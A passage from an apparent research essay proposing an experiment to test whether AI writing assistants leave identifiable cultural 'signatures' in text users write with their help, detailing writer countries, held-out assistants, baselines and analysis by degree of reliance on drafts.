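No study appears to have inferred a model's cultural values, or identified the model, from texts that people wrote with its help. Classifiers can often identify which model produced a text, but they have been given several hundred words of pure model output. Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing experiment comes closer, but no users took part.

Drift counts as a signature only if it identifies the default that caused it, not just that someone used an assistant. Defaults therefore have to pull prose in different directions, as well as with different strength. The drift also has to remain after users edit the text, and it should point to the same default for writers from different cultures unless the assistant adapts to them.

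A test could use eight assistants from companies in several countries. Some writers would get versions of one model with hidden instructions, such as to write deferentially or to prefer American examples, so that researchers would know which defaults the test should find. There is some reason to expect these instructions to have a detectable effect, because when Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, the bias in the edits shifted in predictable directions. On abortion, the bias weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

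The writers should come from the United States, India, Japan and Nigeria, plus at least one other Western country, such as Germany, to separate an American default from a Western one. Each person would write some texts alone and some with a randomly assigned assistant, in random order, on the same set of tasks. The researchers would fix the language of the prompts within each comparison, log every suggestion, and vary how often suggestions appear so that reliance isn't entirely the users' choice. They would also sample every assistant directly to measure its true default, and hide those results from the analysts.

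The analysts would develop their method on six of the assistants. For the other two, they would receive only the finished texts, the baselines and the reliance figures, and would predict each assistant's defaults on scales chosen in advance. To be useful, a prediction would have to be closer to the truth than the average of the six known defaults, which already reflects whatever all the models share. The analysts would then see profiles of all eight assistants and try to match each of the two sets of texts to the right one, with a one in eight chance of guessing any single match.

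The study would have to be large, because Gemini's and Claude's English drafts differed by only 0.63 markers on average. Even with the standard error of 0.2 from the earlier example, this measure alone would barely distinguish them. Combining many features of grammar and wording would help, as would collecting several texts from each person.

The results should also be broken down by reliance. If the analysts succeeded only when writers had kept nearly all of a draft, they would mostly be recognising copied model text, which classifiers can already do. Success at a reliance of 0.3 or 0.4 would be much stronger evidence that the assistant leaves a signature in users' own writing.
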